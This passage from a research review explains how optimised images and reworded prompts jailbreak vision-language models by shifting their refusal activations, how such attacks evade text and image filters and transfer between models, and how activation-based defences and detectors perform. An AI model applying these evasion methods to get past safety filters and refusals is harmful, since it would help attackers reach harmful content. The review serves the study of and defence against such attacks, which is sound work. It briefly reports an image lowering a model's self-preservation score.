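The labels are also a problem because, according to the paper, the vision-language model itself determined whether each input was safe or unsafe. The paper also describes every example in MM-SafetyBench as an unsafe picture paired with a malicious prompt. The "safe" group may therefore consist of harmful requests that the model accepted. If so, the probes learned to predict whether the model would refuse, which is useful for an attacker but doesn't show that the model recognised harm.

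The attack's success does not settle this either, because JailBound usually worked even without the part of its objective that measures distance to the target. Including that part raised the success rate by about 9 points and made the optimisation progress faster and more steadily.

### VISOR's refusal scores

VISOR is the most direct test of whether an image can reproduce a change in activations, because it compares the image with the steering vector it imitates. Phute and Balakrishnan used 128 test items, each with one prepared answer that refuses and one that complies. If the model gives these answers the probabilities *P*ᵣ and *P*꜀, the refusal score for the item is

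100 × *P*ᵣ / (*P*ᵣ + *P*꜀).

The published score is the average over all items. On LLaVA-1.5, the image lowered the score from 64.3 to 41.7 and the vector lowered it to 33.4, so the image achieved about 73% of the vector's reduction. On Idefics2, the image lowered the score from 52.0 to 23.1, while the vector lowered it to 30.0.

These scores measure the probability of the refusal relative to the compliant answer, so they are not attack success rates. If a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.006 and the compliant answer 0.004, the score is 60, even though 99% of the probability belongs to other answers. The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed across items. A score of 42 could mean that the compliant answer was slightly more likely on every item, or that the refusal was much more likely on 42% of items and the compliant answer much more likely on the rest.

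The measure does have the advantage of needing no judge. The starting scores also already include a grey picture with some noise, so attaching an image cannot by itself explain the reduction. A system prompt that told the models to assume good reasons for a request and to be helpful raised the scores instead of lowering them, to 69.8 and 56.5. Images could also be designed to strengthen refusals, and these raised the score to 83.1 on LLaVA-1.5 and 94.0 on Idefics2.

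In a follow-up, VISOR++, Phute and Balakrishnan report standard deviations of 2.1 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 2.4 on Idefics2 for the images that weaken refusals, far smaller than either reduction. They then used a more elaborate method to optimise one image for both models, and the scores fell to 35.3 on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.0 on Idefics2. The joint image therefore did better on LLaVA-1.5 than the image made for that model alone, so the original gap between image and vector may have come partly from the optimisation rather than from a limit on what changing pixels can achieve.

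The joint image had little effect on open-weight models it was not optimised for. Compared with a random image, it lowered refusal scores by 4.8 points on Llama-3.2-11B, 2.7 on two models from the LLaVA family and 0.7 on Qwen2-VL-7B. An image can closely reproduce the effect of a steering vector on a model it was optimised for, but much of that effect does not transfer to other models.

The images seem to weaken refusals without affecting the models' other abilities. With the original refusal-weakening image, LLaVA-1.5's score on the general benchmark MMLU fell only from 49.1% to 49.0%, and Idefics2's stayed at 48.5%.

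### Newer models and independent tests

MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2023. The newest model in the main tests of all three attacks is Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025. There are no known tests of ActMan, JailBound or VISOR on open-weight models released in 2026, and no known independent replications. VISOR++ repeats and extends the VISOR results, but it is by the same two researchers.

Hao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 resisted attacks better than the older MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6, and suggest that safety improves as models become more capable. Four models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the two newer ones were also smaller and were trained differently. The full attack still succeeded on more than 60% of requests to each of the two newer models.

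Activations also control refusals in at least one newer model family. When Briglia and colleagues added a refusal vector to the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model refused in every test case on two datasets. They call this a 100% attack success rate, but the attack was meant to cause refusals and altered the model itself. Their result makes it plausible that an optimised image could also affect this model's refusals, but it can't be used to estimate how often such an image would produce harmful answers.

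*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of image attack on six newer frontier models. The attacks conveyed harmful requests through visual codes, substitutions and puzzles, without optimising anything against activations. They got past the models' safety training, which the researchers take as evidence that safety training on text does not automatically cover harm conveyed by an image.

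## How do these attacks differ from prompt-only jailbreaks on text models?

A prompt-only jailbreak changes only the words a user sends. People wrote the first ones by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search, using gradients to find a suffix, a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Some of these suffixes also jailbroke leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. An optimised suffix is the closest text equivalent of an adversarial image, since attackers use a model's gradients to decide how to change the input in both cases.

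### Pixels and tokens

LLaVA-1.5 takes colour images of 336 by 336 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 338,688 values. A 20-token suffix has only 20 tokens to choose. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, too many to try one by one. There are far more possible images, but the number of possibilities matters less than how well gradients guide the search.

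A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. Pixel values are nearly continuous, since a typical image file allows 256 levels per colour, so one step is less than half a per cent of the range. Many small effects can also add up. If one step in the right direction in each value improves the objective by 0.0001, and the effects simply add, then changing all 338,688 values improves it by about 34.

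The gradient shows how the objective would change if a token's vector moved slightly, but the attacker can only swap the token for another one. Suppose the current token's vector is (1, 1), the gradient points towards (1.3, 1.2), and the nearest other tokens are at (3, 1) and (1, 4). The current token is still the closest to the desired point, so the attacker has to jump to a distant one. The gradient's prediction may not hold that far away, so the attacker then has to run the model to see whether the swap helped.

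An image can also take up more of the decoder's input than a suffix does. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, but Idefics2 compresses one to 64, so the advantage depends on the model's design.

### Objective, access and visibility

Image attacks can target the model's answer, as those of Qi and colleagues did, and text attacks can target activations, so the kind of input does not determine the objective. Song and colleagues cite SCAV, a text attack that manipulates the internal representations of text models. The table compares common prompt-only jailbreaks with the three activation attacks.

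| Attack | What the attacker changes | Objective | Access needed to make it | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Wording | None | Prompts and answers | Readable text |
| Optimised suffix | Tokens after the request | A compliant answer | Weights of at least one model | The request and a strange string |
| VISOR | Image | Activations that a steering vector would produce | Weights | An image that need not look natural |
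| JailBound | Image and suffix | Activations across a probe's boundary | Weights | A nearly unchanged image, and text with a suffix |
| ActMan | Image and wording | Less attention on harmful words, and activations like those of harmless requests | Weights | An altered photograph and a reworded request |

An attacker needs a model's weights to make an optimised suffix or an adversarial image, but can submit either one through an ordinary user account. If a service accepts only text, the attacker can still use suffixes but not images.

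Changes to an image are easier to hide than a suffix added to a text prompt, but how well they are hidden varies between attacks. JailBound's limit on pixel changes was meant to make them imperceptible, and ActMan's limit was four times as large. Hiding the changes matters mainly when someone other than the attacker sees the image, such as a moderator or a person tricked into uploading it.

### Different targets, similar effects

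Any input that makes a model start answering instead of refusing must change the activation behind its first word, whatever the attacker's aim. Yona and colleagues (2025), cited by Azulay and colleagues, found an example in text. When they replaced a harmful word with a harmless one in a series of example sentences, the model's internal representation of the harmless word moved towards that of the harmful one.

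Azulay and colleagues built a visual counterpart. They replaced only the harmful object in a picture with something innocuous, such as a banana. The rest of the scene still suggested the original object, which the accompanying text did not name. They did not optimise the picture against any model's activations.

They then computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B by the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured its cosine similarity with the activations at the end of each prompt. In the later layers, the similarity was highest for harmful requests written as text and lower for requests with harmful images. It nearly collapsed when the object in the image was replaced. Replacing harmful words in a text-only prompt also lowered it substantially. A jailbreak can therefore weaken the refusal signal without using an image or optimizing for a change in activations.

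The signal might be low because the model didn't understand what the user wanted. Azulay and colleagues tested two visual replacement attacks on this model, one replacing objects and the other replacing words shown in pictures, and the judges classed between 45% and 63% of the answers as misunderstandings. Object replacement still produced a harmful answer to 41.1% of requests within five tries.

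Another experiment suggests that a model can infer the missing object. The researchers applied the output matrix of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B to activations from its successive layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows the words each layer would favour. Words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the later layers even after the replacement. Azulay and colleagues propose that the model infers the harmful meaning too late for its refusal mechanism to respond. This resembles the text jailbreaks in which Zhao and colleagues found a weaker refusal signal alongside an intact harmfulness signal.

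The researchers call this analysis preliminary. The two measurements come from different models, and neither experiment restored the refusal signal to see whether refusals would return. The results show that the signal falls, but not that this causes the harmful answers.

### What a text filter can see

Many services run a separate classifier over the user's text before the main model answers. Whether this classifier can catch an attack depends much more on where the harmful content is than on the attack's objective.

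An optimised suffix leaves the original request readable in the prompt, so a filter can detect the request and may also flag the suffix as unlike normal writing. A handwritten pretext can disguise the user's purpose, but the filter still receives the whole pretext as text.

An image that only weakens refusals also leaves the request readable in the text prompt. Pixels optimised against the vision-language model have no effect on a filter that reads only text, so an attack like VISOR could suppress the model's own refusal and still fail because the filter blocks the question. ActMan is harder to filter because it rewords the request to give it an innocent-looking purpose.

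Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised an image and tested it on closed models together with written instructions. For these tests, they toned down a phrase in the instructions because they expected keyword detection, and left out the most harmful requests, partly to reduce the risk that providers would block them.

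The attacks by Azulay and colleagues give a text filter much less to detect than prompt-only jailbreaks do. One attack encodes the request in invented symbols and includes an image that explains them, so the text contains only neutral decoding instructions. In the object-replacement attack, the image shows a banana in place of a weapon, so an image filter that searches for weapons would not find one either. The harmful content becomes readable in the model's answer, where an output filter can look for it. In a test by Azulay and colleagues, a small output classifier flagged most of the compliant answers to the symbol attack and rarely flagged refusals.

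### Images that worked on only one model

An attacker cannot compute gradients through a closed model, so an optimised attack on one usually has to be developed on other models and transferred. Early evidence suggested that text attacks transferred better than image attacks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 vision-language models and found it very difficult to make a single image that worked broadly across them. They had expected images to transfer much as adversarial text suffixes had.

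Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical weights and differed only in the amount or type of visual training. It failed between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, where the first stage typically trains only the connector. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the decoder is critical.

In the audit by Yin and colleagues, images moved the activations of two models in nearly perpendicular directions. There would then be no particular reason to expect pixels tuned to push one model towards compliance to push another the same way. Text models also have different activations, but they learn their tokens from similar writing, which may help a suffix that works on one model work on another.

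Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may offer too many degrees of freedom for an attack to transfer. With hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, the optimisation can exploit peculiarities of one model that no other model has. Cui and colleagues, however, argue that short text suffixes restrict transfer. Both could be right if an attack needs enough freedom to work, but not so much that it fits only one model.

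Phute and Balakrishnan provide the most direct test of transfer for an activation objective, because their attack changes only the image. The VISOR++ image that imitated steering vectors on two open-weight models barely affected refusals on closed ones. The share of test items that GPT-4V refused fell from 50.4% with a random image to 47.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 46.4% to 45.7%. On a set of 128 items, these drops equal about three items and one item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share stayed at 60.9%. Images for other behaviours transferred somewhat better, and GPT-4 Turbo's self-preservation score fell by 7.6 points.

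### Why later papers report much higher rates

Song and colleagues report that JailBound succeeded on 75.24% of MM-SafetyBench requests to GPT-4o, 70.06% to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56.55% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 31.85%, 18.75% and 20.48% without an attack. Hao and colleagues report lower rates for ActMan inputs made on Qwen2.5-VL. These inputs succeeded on 42.98% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 27.12% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, and on 54.46% and 37.88% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

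Both groups also tested three older attacks on the same two closed models with MM-SafetyBench: the images of Qi and colleagues, FigStep, and UMK, which optimises an image and a text suffix together. They got very different results for the same attacks, so we can't conclude that JailBound transfers better.

| Attack | GPT-4o, Song and colleagues | GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Song and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Hao and colleagues |
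|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of Qi and colleagues | 28.45% | 4.94% | 37.98% | 9.40% |
| UMK | 50.77% | 13.10% | 51.79% | 13.87% |
| FigStep | 35.36% | 25.48% | 31.19% | 52.26% |
| The group's own attack | 75.24% | 42.98% | 70.06% | 54.46% |

The two papers' results for UMK on GPT-4o are 38 points apart. That is more than the 32 points between JailBound and ActMan, so differences in testing could account for all of that gap. The choice of judge probably explains part of the discrepancy, since Song and colleagues only checked for refusal phrases and Hao and colleagues used a stricter classifier. But FigStep did better on Gemini under the stricter judge, so something else must differ too, perhaps the images or the model version.

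The choice of requests explains only part of JailBound's success. Without the requests for legal, financial and health advice, its success rate on GPT-4o falls only to about 72%, and the rate without an attack falls to about 22%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the remaining requests succeed about 48% of the time with the attack and 9% without it.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between topics. On Claude, JailBound raised the rate for fraud from 0.65% to 38.31% but left the rate for illegal activity at 1.03%. FigStep, a much simpler attack, reached 19.59% on illegal activity in the same test.

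JailBound clearly made closed models refuse less often by the measure Song and colleagues used, but it is less clear whether the answers were harmful. The team's usefulness scores appear to come from an open-weight model, so they are not enough to tell whether GPT-4o's answers were harmful.

### Did the image transfer, or the text?

JailBound and ActMan both change the text along with the image, and neither paper tests the two changes separately on closed models, so their success on those models could come mostly from the text. JailBound adds a suffix, and suffixes were already known to transfer between models. ActMan rewrites the request in ordinary language that any capable model can understand, whereas a pattern of pixels may affect only the model used to produce it.

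The comparisons by Hao and colleagues suggest that ActMan's success comes more from its text than from its images. On GPT-4o, the images of Qi and colleagues succeeded on only 1.54% of AdvBench requests. HIMRD, which has no activation objective, reached 23.85% on AdvBench and 41.19% on MM-SafetyBench. ActMan beat HIMRD by 3.3 points on AdvBench (17 of 520 requests) and 1.8 points on MM-SafetyBench. An obvious control would be to send ActMan's reworded requests to GPT-4o with an unaltered photograph.

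Cui and colleagues ran a similar control on open-weight models. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B alone, using an objective based on the meaning of the model's answer instead of its internal activations. They then tested the image on other models with the same adjusted wording. The table gives AdvBench success rates for the wording without an image, with a freely optimised image, and with the final image, whose optimisation favoured simpler patterns.

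| Model | Wording only | Freely optimised image | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.38% | 27.69% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.38% | 2.31% | 35.77% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.15% | 80.00% | 92.88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12% | 9.42% | 30.00% |

LLaVA-1.6 complied with the wording alone, so its high rate is not evidence that the image transferred. On the other three models, the final image made a large difference. The freely optimised image helped much less, so the mere presence of an image cannot explain this difference. Restricting the patterns improved transfer, as expected if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about excess freedom. The final image contained shapes that resembled text, which models from different families may process in similar ways.

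Attacks also modestly raised scores from a second automatic scorer, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.02 without an attack to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. In tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, attacks generally transferred less well to larger target models.

These results show that image jailbreaks can transfer between open-weight models with different designs, but not that targeting activations helps, since this attack targeted the output. VISOR++, which targeted only activations and left the text unchanged, transferred least.

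Cui and colleagues' evidence is weaker for closed models. Success rates rose from 26% to 38.78% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The average rose from 20% to 32.26%. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 requests, so each increase would be only five to seven more successes. UMK did almost as well on GPT-4.1 nano, at 37.78%. For these models, Cui and colleagues also don't report how well the wording works without the image, the control that makes their open-weight results convincing.

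### Newer closed models

All the closed models in these transfer tests were either small or from early 2025 or earlier. Azulay and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with hand-designed images. They paired each visual attack with a text version and counted an attack as successful if any of five tries worked.

Whether images or text worked better depended on the attack and the model. When the researchers encoded requests in symbols, the visual version succeeded on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the text version on 10.7%. The visual version did slightly better on GPT-5.2 (8.2% and 5.7%) and slightly worse on Gemini 3.1 Pro (14.5% and 15.1%). When they hid the harmful idea in a riddle, text did better on every model tested with both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, complied with 39.6% of the text riddles and 13.8% of the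 visual ones, partly because models misunderstood the pictures more often.

Five older image attacks did poorly on GPT-5.2, with none above 10.8%, but FigStep reached 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These results show that some recent closed models remain vulnerable to harmful requests conveyed by images. The researchers did not study transfer between models, so their results do not show whether an image optimised against an open-weight model's activations would work on any of these closed models.

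## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Developers can use a model's activations to defend it, just as attackers use them to jailbreak it. Some defences correct the activations while the model runs. Others use the activations to detect a jailbreak so that a service can block it, and still others change the model's training so that refusals are harder to remove.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a defence's effect on harmless requests matters as much as its effect on attacks. A defence may make the model refuse more harmless requests or answer them less well. Most studies measure answer quality, using exams and questions about pictures, but include little about refusals of harmless requests.

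### Correcting the activations

Adding an image to a request shifts the model's activations, and several defences subtract part of that shift.

According to Wei and colleagues, CMRM, the defence proposed in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measures the shift a blank image causes and subtracts it from the activations for the real image. ShiftDC, by Zou and colleagues, compares the request with a version that replaces the image with a caption, and removes only the part of the shift that lies along the line between harmful and harmless text. JRS-Rem, by Wei and colleagues, removes the part of the shift along their jailbreak direction, which runs from refused to fulfilled harmful requests. ReGap, by Guo and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the average drift, which is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

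The imaginary model with two numbers per activation shows the difference. The first number is again the position along the refusal direction. Suppose a harmful request produces (3, 1) as text and (1.8, 3) with an image, a shift of (−1.2, 2). Suppose also that a blank image causes a shift of (−1, 1), the jailbreak direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the average drift is (0, 2). ReGap subtracts half of that average drift.

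| Defence | What it subtracts | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | The blank-image shift, (−1, 1) | (2.8, 2) |
| ShiftDC | The part of the shift along the refusal direction, (−1.2, 0) | (3, 3) |
| JRS-Rem | The part of the shift along the jailbreak direction, (−1.73, 1.30) | (3.53, 1.70) |
| ReGap | Half the average drift, (0, 1) | (1.8, 2) |

ShiftDC restores the first number to its value without the image. ReGap does not adjust it and relies on the later layers to move the request towards refusal once the drift is smaller.

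JRS-Rem and ReGap also try to avoid disturbing harmless requests. JRS-Rem makes a correction only if the cosine similarity between the shift and the jailbreak direction is above a threshold. ReGap makes a small trial correction and measures how far the later layers then move the request towards refusal. If they move it far, ReGap applies a stronger correction, and otherwise a weaker one or none. Both methods need extra passes over the input before the model starts its answer.

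### Strengthening refusal with a direction from text

A defence can also push activations towards refusal, using a refusal direction computed from text alone. This is attractive because harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 by amplifying each activation's existing component along the direction. In most layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. In one layer of Gemma 3, however, the model also refused 96.4% of the safe queries.

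Activations for both safe and unsafe images had a large component along the refusal direction, so D'Incà and colleagues first subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured pictures. For example, if that average lies at 4 along the refusal direction, a safe photograph at 3.5 becomes −0.5 and an unsafe one at 4.8 becomes 0.8. Their method, MARS, pushes only activations with positive values further towards refusal, and by no more than the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. They report that MARS increased Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4%, presumably in percentage points.

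Guo and colleagues tested a defence without such precautions, adding a fixed refusal vector to every input. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, this reduced the average attack success rate from 65.7% to 3.3%, but accuracy on OmniBench, a test that combines images and sound, fell from 32.4% to 15.0%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so many of the answers were probably refusals or unusable text.

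### How well the corrections did in their developers' tests

Wei and colleagues compared JRS-Rem with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two of them don't change the activations: AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO replaces the image with a caption. The first three columns give attack success rates, in per cent, for openly harmful text with images that combine pictures and keywords. The other three give scores on ordinary tasks: open questions about pictures (MM-Vet), school science (ScienceQA), and yes-or-no questions about pictures (MME, out of 2,800).

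| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

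JRS-Rem had the lowest attack success rate on all three sets and almost no effect on the ordinary tasks. A correction of equal size in a random direction left the rate on HADES at 84.2%, so the choice of direction mattered.

The threshold does much to preserve accuracy on ordinary questions. When Wei and colleagues set it to zero, ScienceQA accuracy fell to 59.3%, while attack success on HADES fell only one point further, to 11.4%. The unchanged MME score suggests that at the normal threshold the method rarely or never intervened on those questions. But ordinary questions about pictures are easy to tell apart from requests for help with violence, and none of the three tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about storing a kitchen knife safely.

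JRS-Rem was weaker when only the image conveyed the harm. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the attack success rate for such HADES requests from 67.0% to 35.3%, about the same as AdaShield's 35.2%. On InternVL-Chat-19B, though, it reduced the rate from 67.7% to 3.6%. The newest model tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, already had a rate of only 2.4% on openly harmful HADES requests, so the fall to 0.9% is hard to interpret. JRS-Rem also lowered that model's ScienceQA accuracy by 1.5 points.

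The poor results for ShiftDC and CMRM come from a rival team's implementations. Guo and colleagues also built their own version of ShiftDC and found it more competitive. The next table gives attack success rates (%) from their tests.

| Model | Test set | No defence | ShiftDC | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Omni-SafetyBench | 65.7 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Omni-SafetyBench | 64.1 | 47.1 | 27.8 |
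| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Omni-SafetyBench | 54.5 | 29.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | MM-SafetyBench | 76.8 | 46.3 | 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | MM-SafetyBench | 69.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | MM-SafetyBench | 58.1 | 26.9 | 36.3 |

The Omni-SafetyBench figures are averages that include audio and video. For images alone, ReGap reduced the rate from 82.1% to 17.1% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 86.4% to 30.6% on MiniCPM-o-4.5 and from 83.8% to 48.5% on Qwen3-Omni-30B.

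On MM-SafetyBench, ReGap barely helped MiniCPM-o-4.5, and ShiftDC did better than ReGap on two of the three models. Guo and colleagues calculated the drift from a separate part of Omni-SafetyBench, so the correction may suit that set's images better than new ones. In a separate check, ReGap's trial correction identified every harmful image input for MiniCPM-o-4.5, so the decision about when to correct was probably not the problem. The scoring also differed, because any answer on MM-SafetyBench that wasn't a refusal was counted as a successful attack, even for the set's milder requests.

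ReGap didn't lower general ability. OmniBench accuracy rose slightly on all three models, from 32.4% to 34.8% on the smallest. ShiftDC's effect was erratic, and on an audio test it reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy from 66.0% to 3.2%, apparently because the model produced meaningless text. As with JRS-Rem, these tests don't measure false refusals directly.

ReGap's extra processing raised the average time per request on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds. On Qwen3-Omni, the average fell from 6.07 to 3.90 seconds, perhaps only because the answers were shorter, as refusals usually are. The models' generation speed fell by 4% to 11%.

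### An audit with a random control

Yin and colleagues compared five candidate methods under the same conditions, at three depths in each of five models (15 model-layer pairs). Shared conditions matter because teams that test their own methods on different models can each find that theirs is best. The harmful requests came with images from four jailbreak test sets, including FigStep and HADES.

The first candidate was the average shift caused by benign images. For each request, the researchers replaced the activation *h* with

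*h*′ = *h* − ‖Δ‖ *ŝ*,

where *ŝ* is the average shift scaled to length one and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift that a benign image causes for that request. Two other candidates replaced *ŝ* with a refusal direction from text or with the difference between the average jailbreak and benign shifts. The fourth was a random direction of equal size, and the fifth was an instruction in the prompt to ignore the image.

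Yin and colleagues call the text direction "CMRM-like" and the jailbreak-minus-benign difference "ShiftDC-like", but neither matches the method it is named after as Wei and colleagues describe it. In their description, CMRM subtracts the shift that a blank image produces, so the audit's first candidate resembles it more closely. The audit is therefore a good test of the directions, but it is weak evidence about which published defence is better.

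LLaVA-1.5-7B refused all 63 requests as plain text, but only 10 (15.9%) when they came with jailbreak images. Subtracting the average activation shift at one middle layer raised this to 39 (61.9%), restoring a little over half of the lost refusals. A random shift of the same size left the count at 10, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the improvement.

The average shift clearly outperformed the random direction in 13 of the 15 pairs, or in 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gains were larger in later layers.

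The size of the effect is less certain. In the audit's comparison of all five candidates, the same correction at the same LLaVA layer raised the refusal rate only to 0.349, and a third run, on 40 requests, reached 0.325. Yin and colleagues attribute the comparison's lower result to its including requests used to calculate the direction. That would normally make a defence look better, and the refusal rate without a defence was 0.159 both times, so the explanation seems incomplete. Averaged over all 15 pairs, the gain was 0.41 in the dedicated test and 0.22 in the comparison.

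The table shows the results of that comparison. The last column gives the number of pairs on which no other candidate both restored more refusals and preserved more accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images.

| Candidate | Average gain in refusal rate | Pairs where no other did better on both |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the image | 0.267 | 9 |
| Jailbreak shift minus benign shift | 0.259 | 7 |
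| Average benign-image shift | 0.219 | 7 |
| Refusal direction from text | 0.171 | 2 |
| Random direction | −0.010 | 2 |

No candidate was best on every model. The instruction did best on Qwen2.5-VL, and the jailbreak-minus-benign difference did best on Qwen2-VL-2B. The average shift did well on Pixtral and on LLaVA-1.5, where it tied with the jailbreak-minus-benign difference. The counts are also sensitive to noise. Even the random direction was unbeaten on two pairs, because it happened to give slightly higher MMBench accuracy.

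The instruction's success weakens the case for methods that need access to activations, because anyone who can write a prompt can use it. But its wording mattered a great deal. The 0.267 comes from an emphatic version, and the published results for a plain version average only about 0.08. The instruction may simply make some models more cautious. It doesn't seem to work by making the model ignore the image, since Qwen2.5-VL answered 73.5% of one set of MMBench questions correctly with or without the instruction, compared with 26.5% when it had no image.

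Corrections did not transfer between the two models whose activations had the same number of dimensions. When Yin and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-13B's average shift to correct Pixtral-12B, the refusal rate fell slightly, whereas Pixtral's own average shift had raised it to between 0.70 and 0.90. The test covered only 20 requests, but the difference is large. A service therefore has to calculate the correction separately for each model, which requires only harmless images and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

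Subtracting the average shift changed MMBench accuracy by at most about three points, which is close to the measurement noise. However, the accuracy figures are identical to those for the refusal direction from text in all 30 measurements, even though the two directions differ and restored different numbers of refusals. The researchers may have mistakenly used the same vector for both sets of accuracy tests. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage to longer answers, which may be why CMRM seemed to harm performance so much more in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

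### When the judge changes

Yin and colleagues first counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained a typical refusal phrase. When they rescored the answers with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain from subtracting the average shift fell from 0.41 to 0.08.

The main reason is that the language model counted soft refusals and evasive answers, so it found far more refusals before any defence was applied. Its starting rates were between 0.81 and 0.95, compared with 0.11 to 0.32 for the phrase list. This left room for a gain of at most 0.05 to 0.19, depending on the starting rate, so a gain of 0.08 could be a large share of the possible improvement.

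The language model's labels and the phrase list's labels agreed only 43% of the time, which casts doubt on the original figures. If the language model's labels are correct, most of the supposed jailbreaks had already failed, and the correction mainly turned evasive answers into explicit refusals. If the phrase list's labels are correct, the language model counted far too many successful jailbreaks as failures. By both methods, the average shift helped more than a random direction on 13 of the 15 pairs, so the evidence that direction matters is much stronger than the evidence for how much protection the correction gives.

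### Protection against optimised attacks

Most images in these tests were generated pictures or harmful words rendered as images, not pixels optimised against the model. Wei and colleagues included one set optimised to make LLaVA-1.5-7B begin its answer by complying. JRS-Rem reduced that set's attack success rate from 76.1% to 11.3%.

The best evidence on defending against activation attacks comes from Hao and colleagues, who tested the ActMan attack against ASTRA. This defence subtracts a steering vector derived from adversarial images from the model's activations, by an amount that depends on how closely the activation matches that vector. ASTRA partially protected LLaVA-1.6 on AdvBench, reducing ActMan's success rate from 88.08% to 53.85%.

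ActMan's reworded requests succeeded about 67% of the time on this model without the altered image, so ASTRA seems to have done more than cancel the image's effect. JRS-Rem corrects only the changes an image causes, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't designed to stop text-only jailbreaks.

Attackers who know how a defence works can sometimes weaken it, so tests against attackers who don't know may overstate the protection. Yin and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not adapt. Wei and colleagues ran one test of JRS-Rem against an attacker with full knowledge of it, using 100 requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack succeeded on at most 14% of them, compared with 12% for an attack made without that knowledge and 79% with no defence. This result is encouraging, but the defence's own developers ran the test, using one type of attack on a model from 2023.

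### Detecting a jailbreak instead of correcting it

A detector leaves the model's activations unchanged and uses them to decide whether to block a request. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of refusal in the activations. It uses the logit lens to turn activations from several layers into scores for words, then measures how closely those scores match a set of typical refusal words. If the match is strong enough, the service can refuse the request even if the model would have answered it.

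Detecting attacks from activations can work only if some trace of harm or refusal survives in them. Wei and colleagues hypothesise that models recognise the harm and answer anyway, which would favour detection. If Zou and colleagues are right that images can prevent a model from recognising the harm, a detector has less signal to use.

A detector affects a harmless request only when it raises a false alarm. ReGap's trial correction, which also sorts inputs into harmful and harmless, gives a sense of how often this might happen. For images on Qwen3-Omni, Guo and colleagues report that it correctly identified 91.15% of harmful inputs and 98.6% of harmless ones. If a service with the same error rates received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch about 91 of the harmful requests and miss 9. It would also flag about 139 harmless requests, so most flagged requests would be harmless.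 A false alarm in ReGap only leads to a stronger correction, but a detector that blocks requests would turn each false alarm into a refusal.

Real error rates could be much higher, because detectors can fail on new kinds of request, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. A detector therefore needs testing on harmful requests from new sources and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Training refusals that are harder to remove

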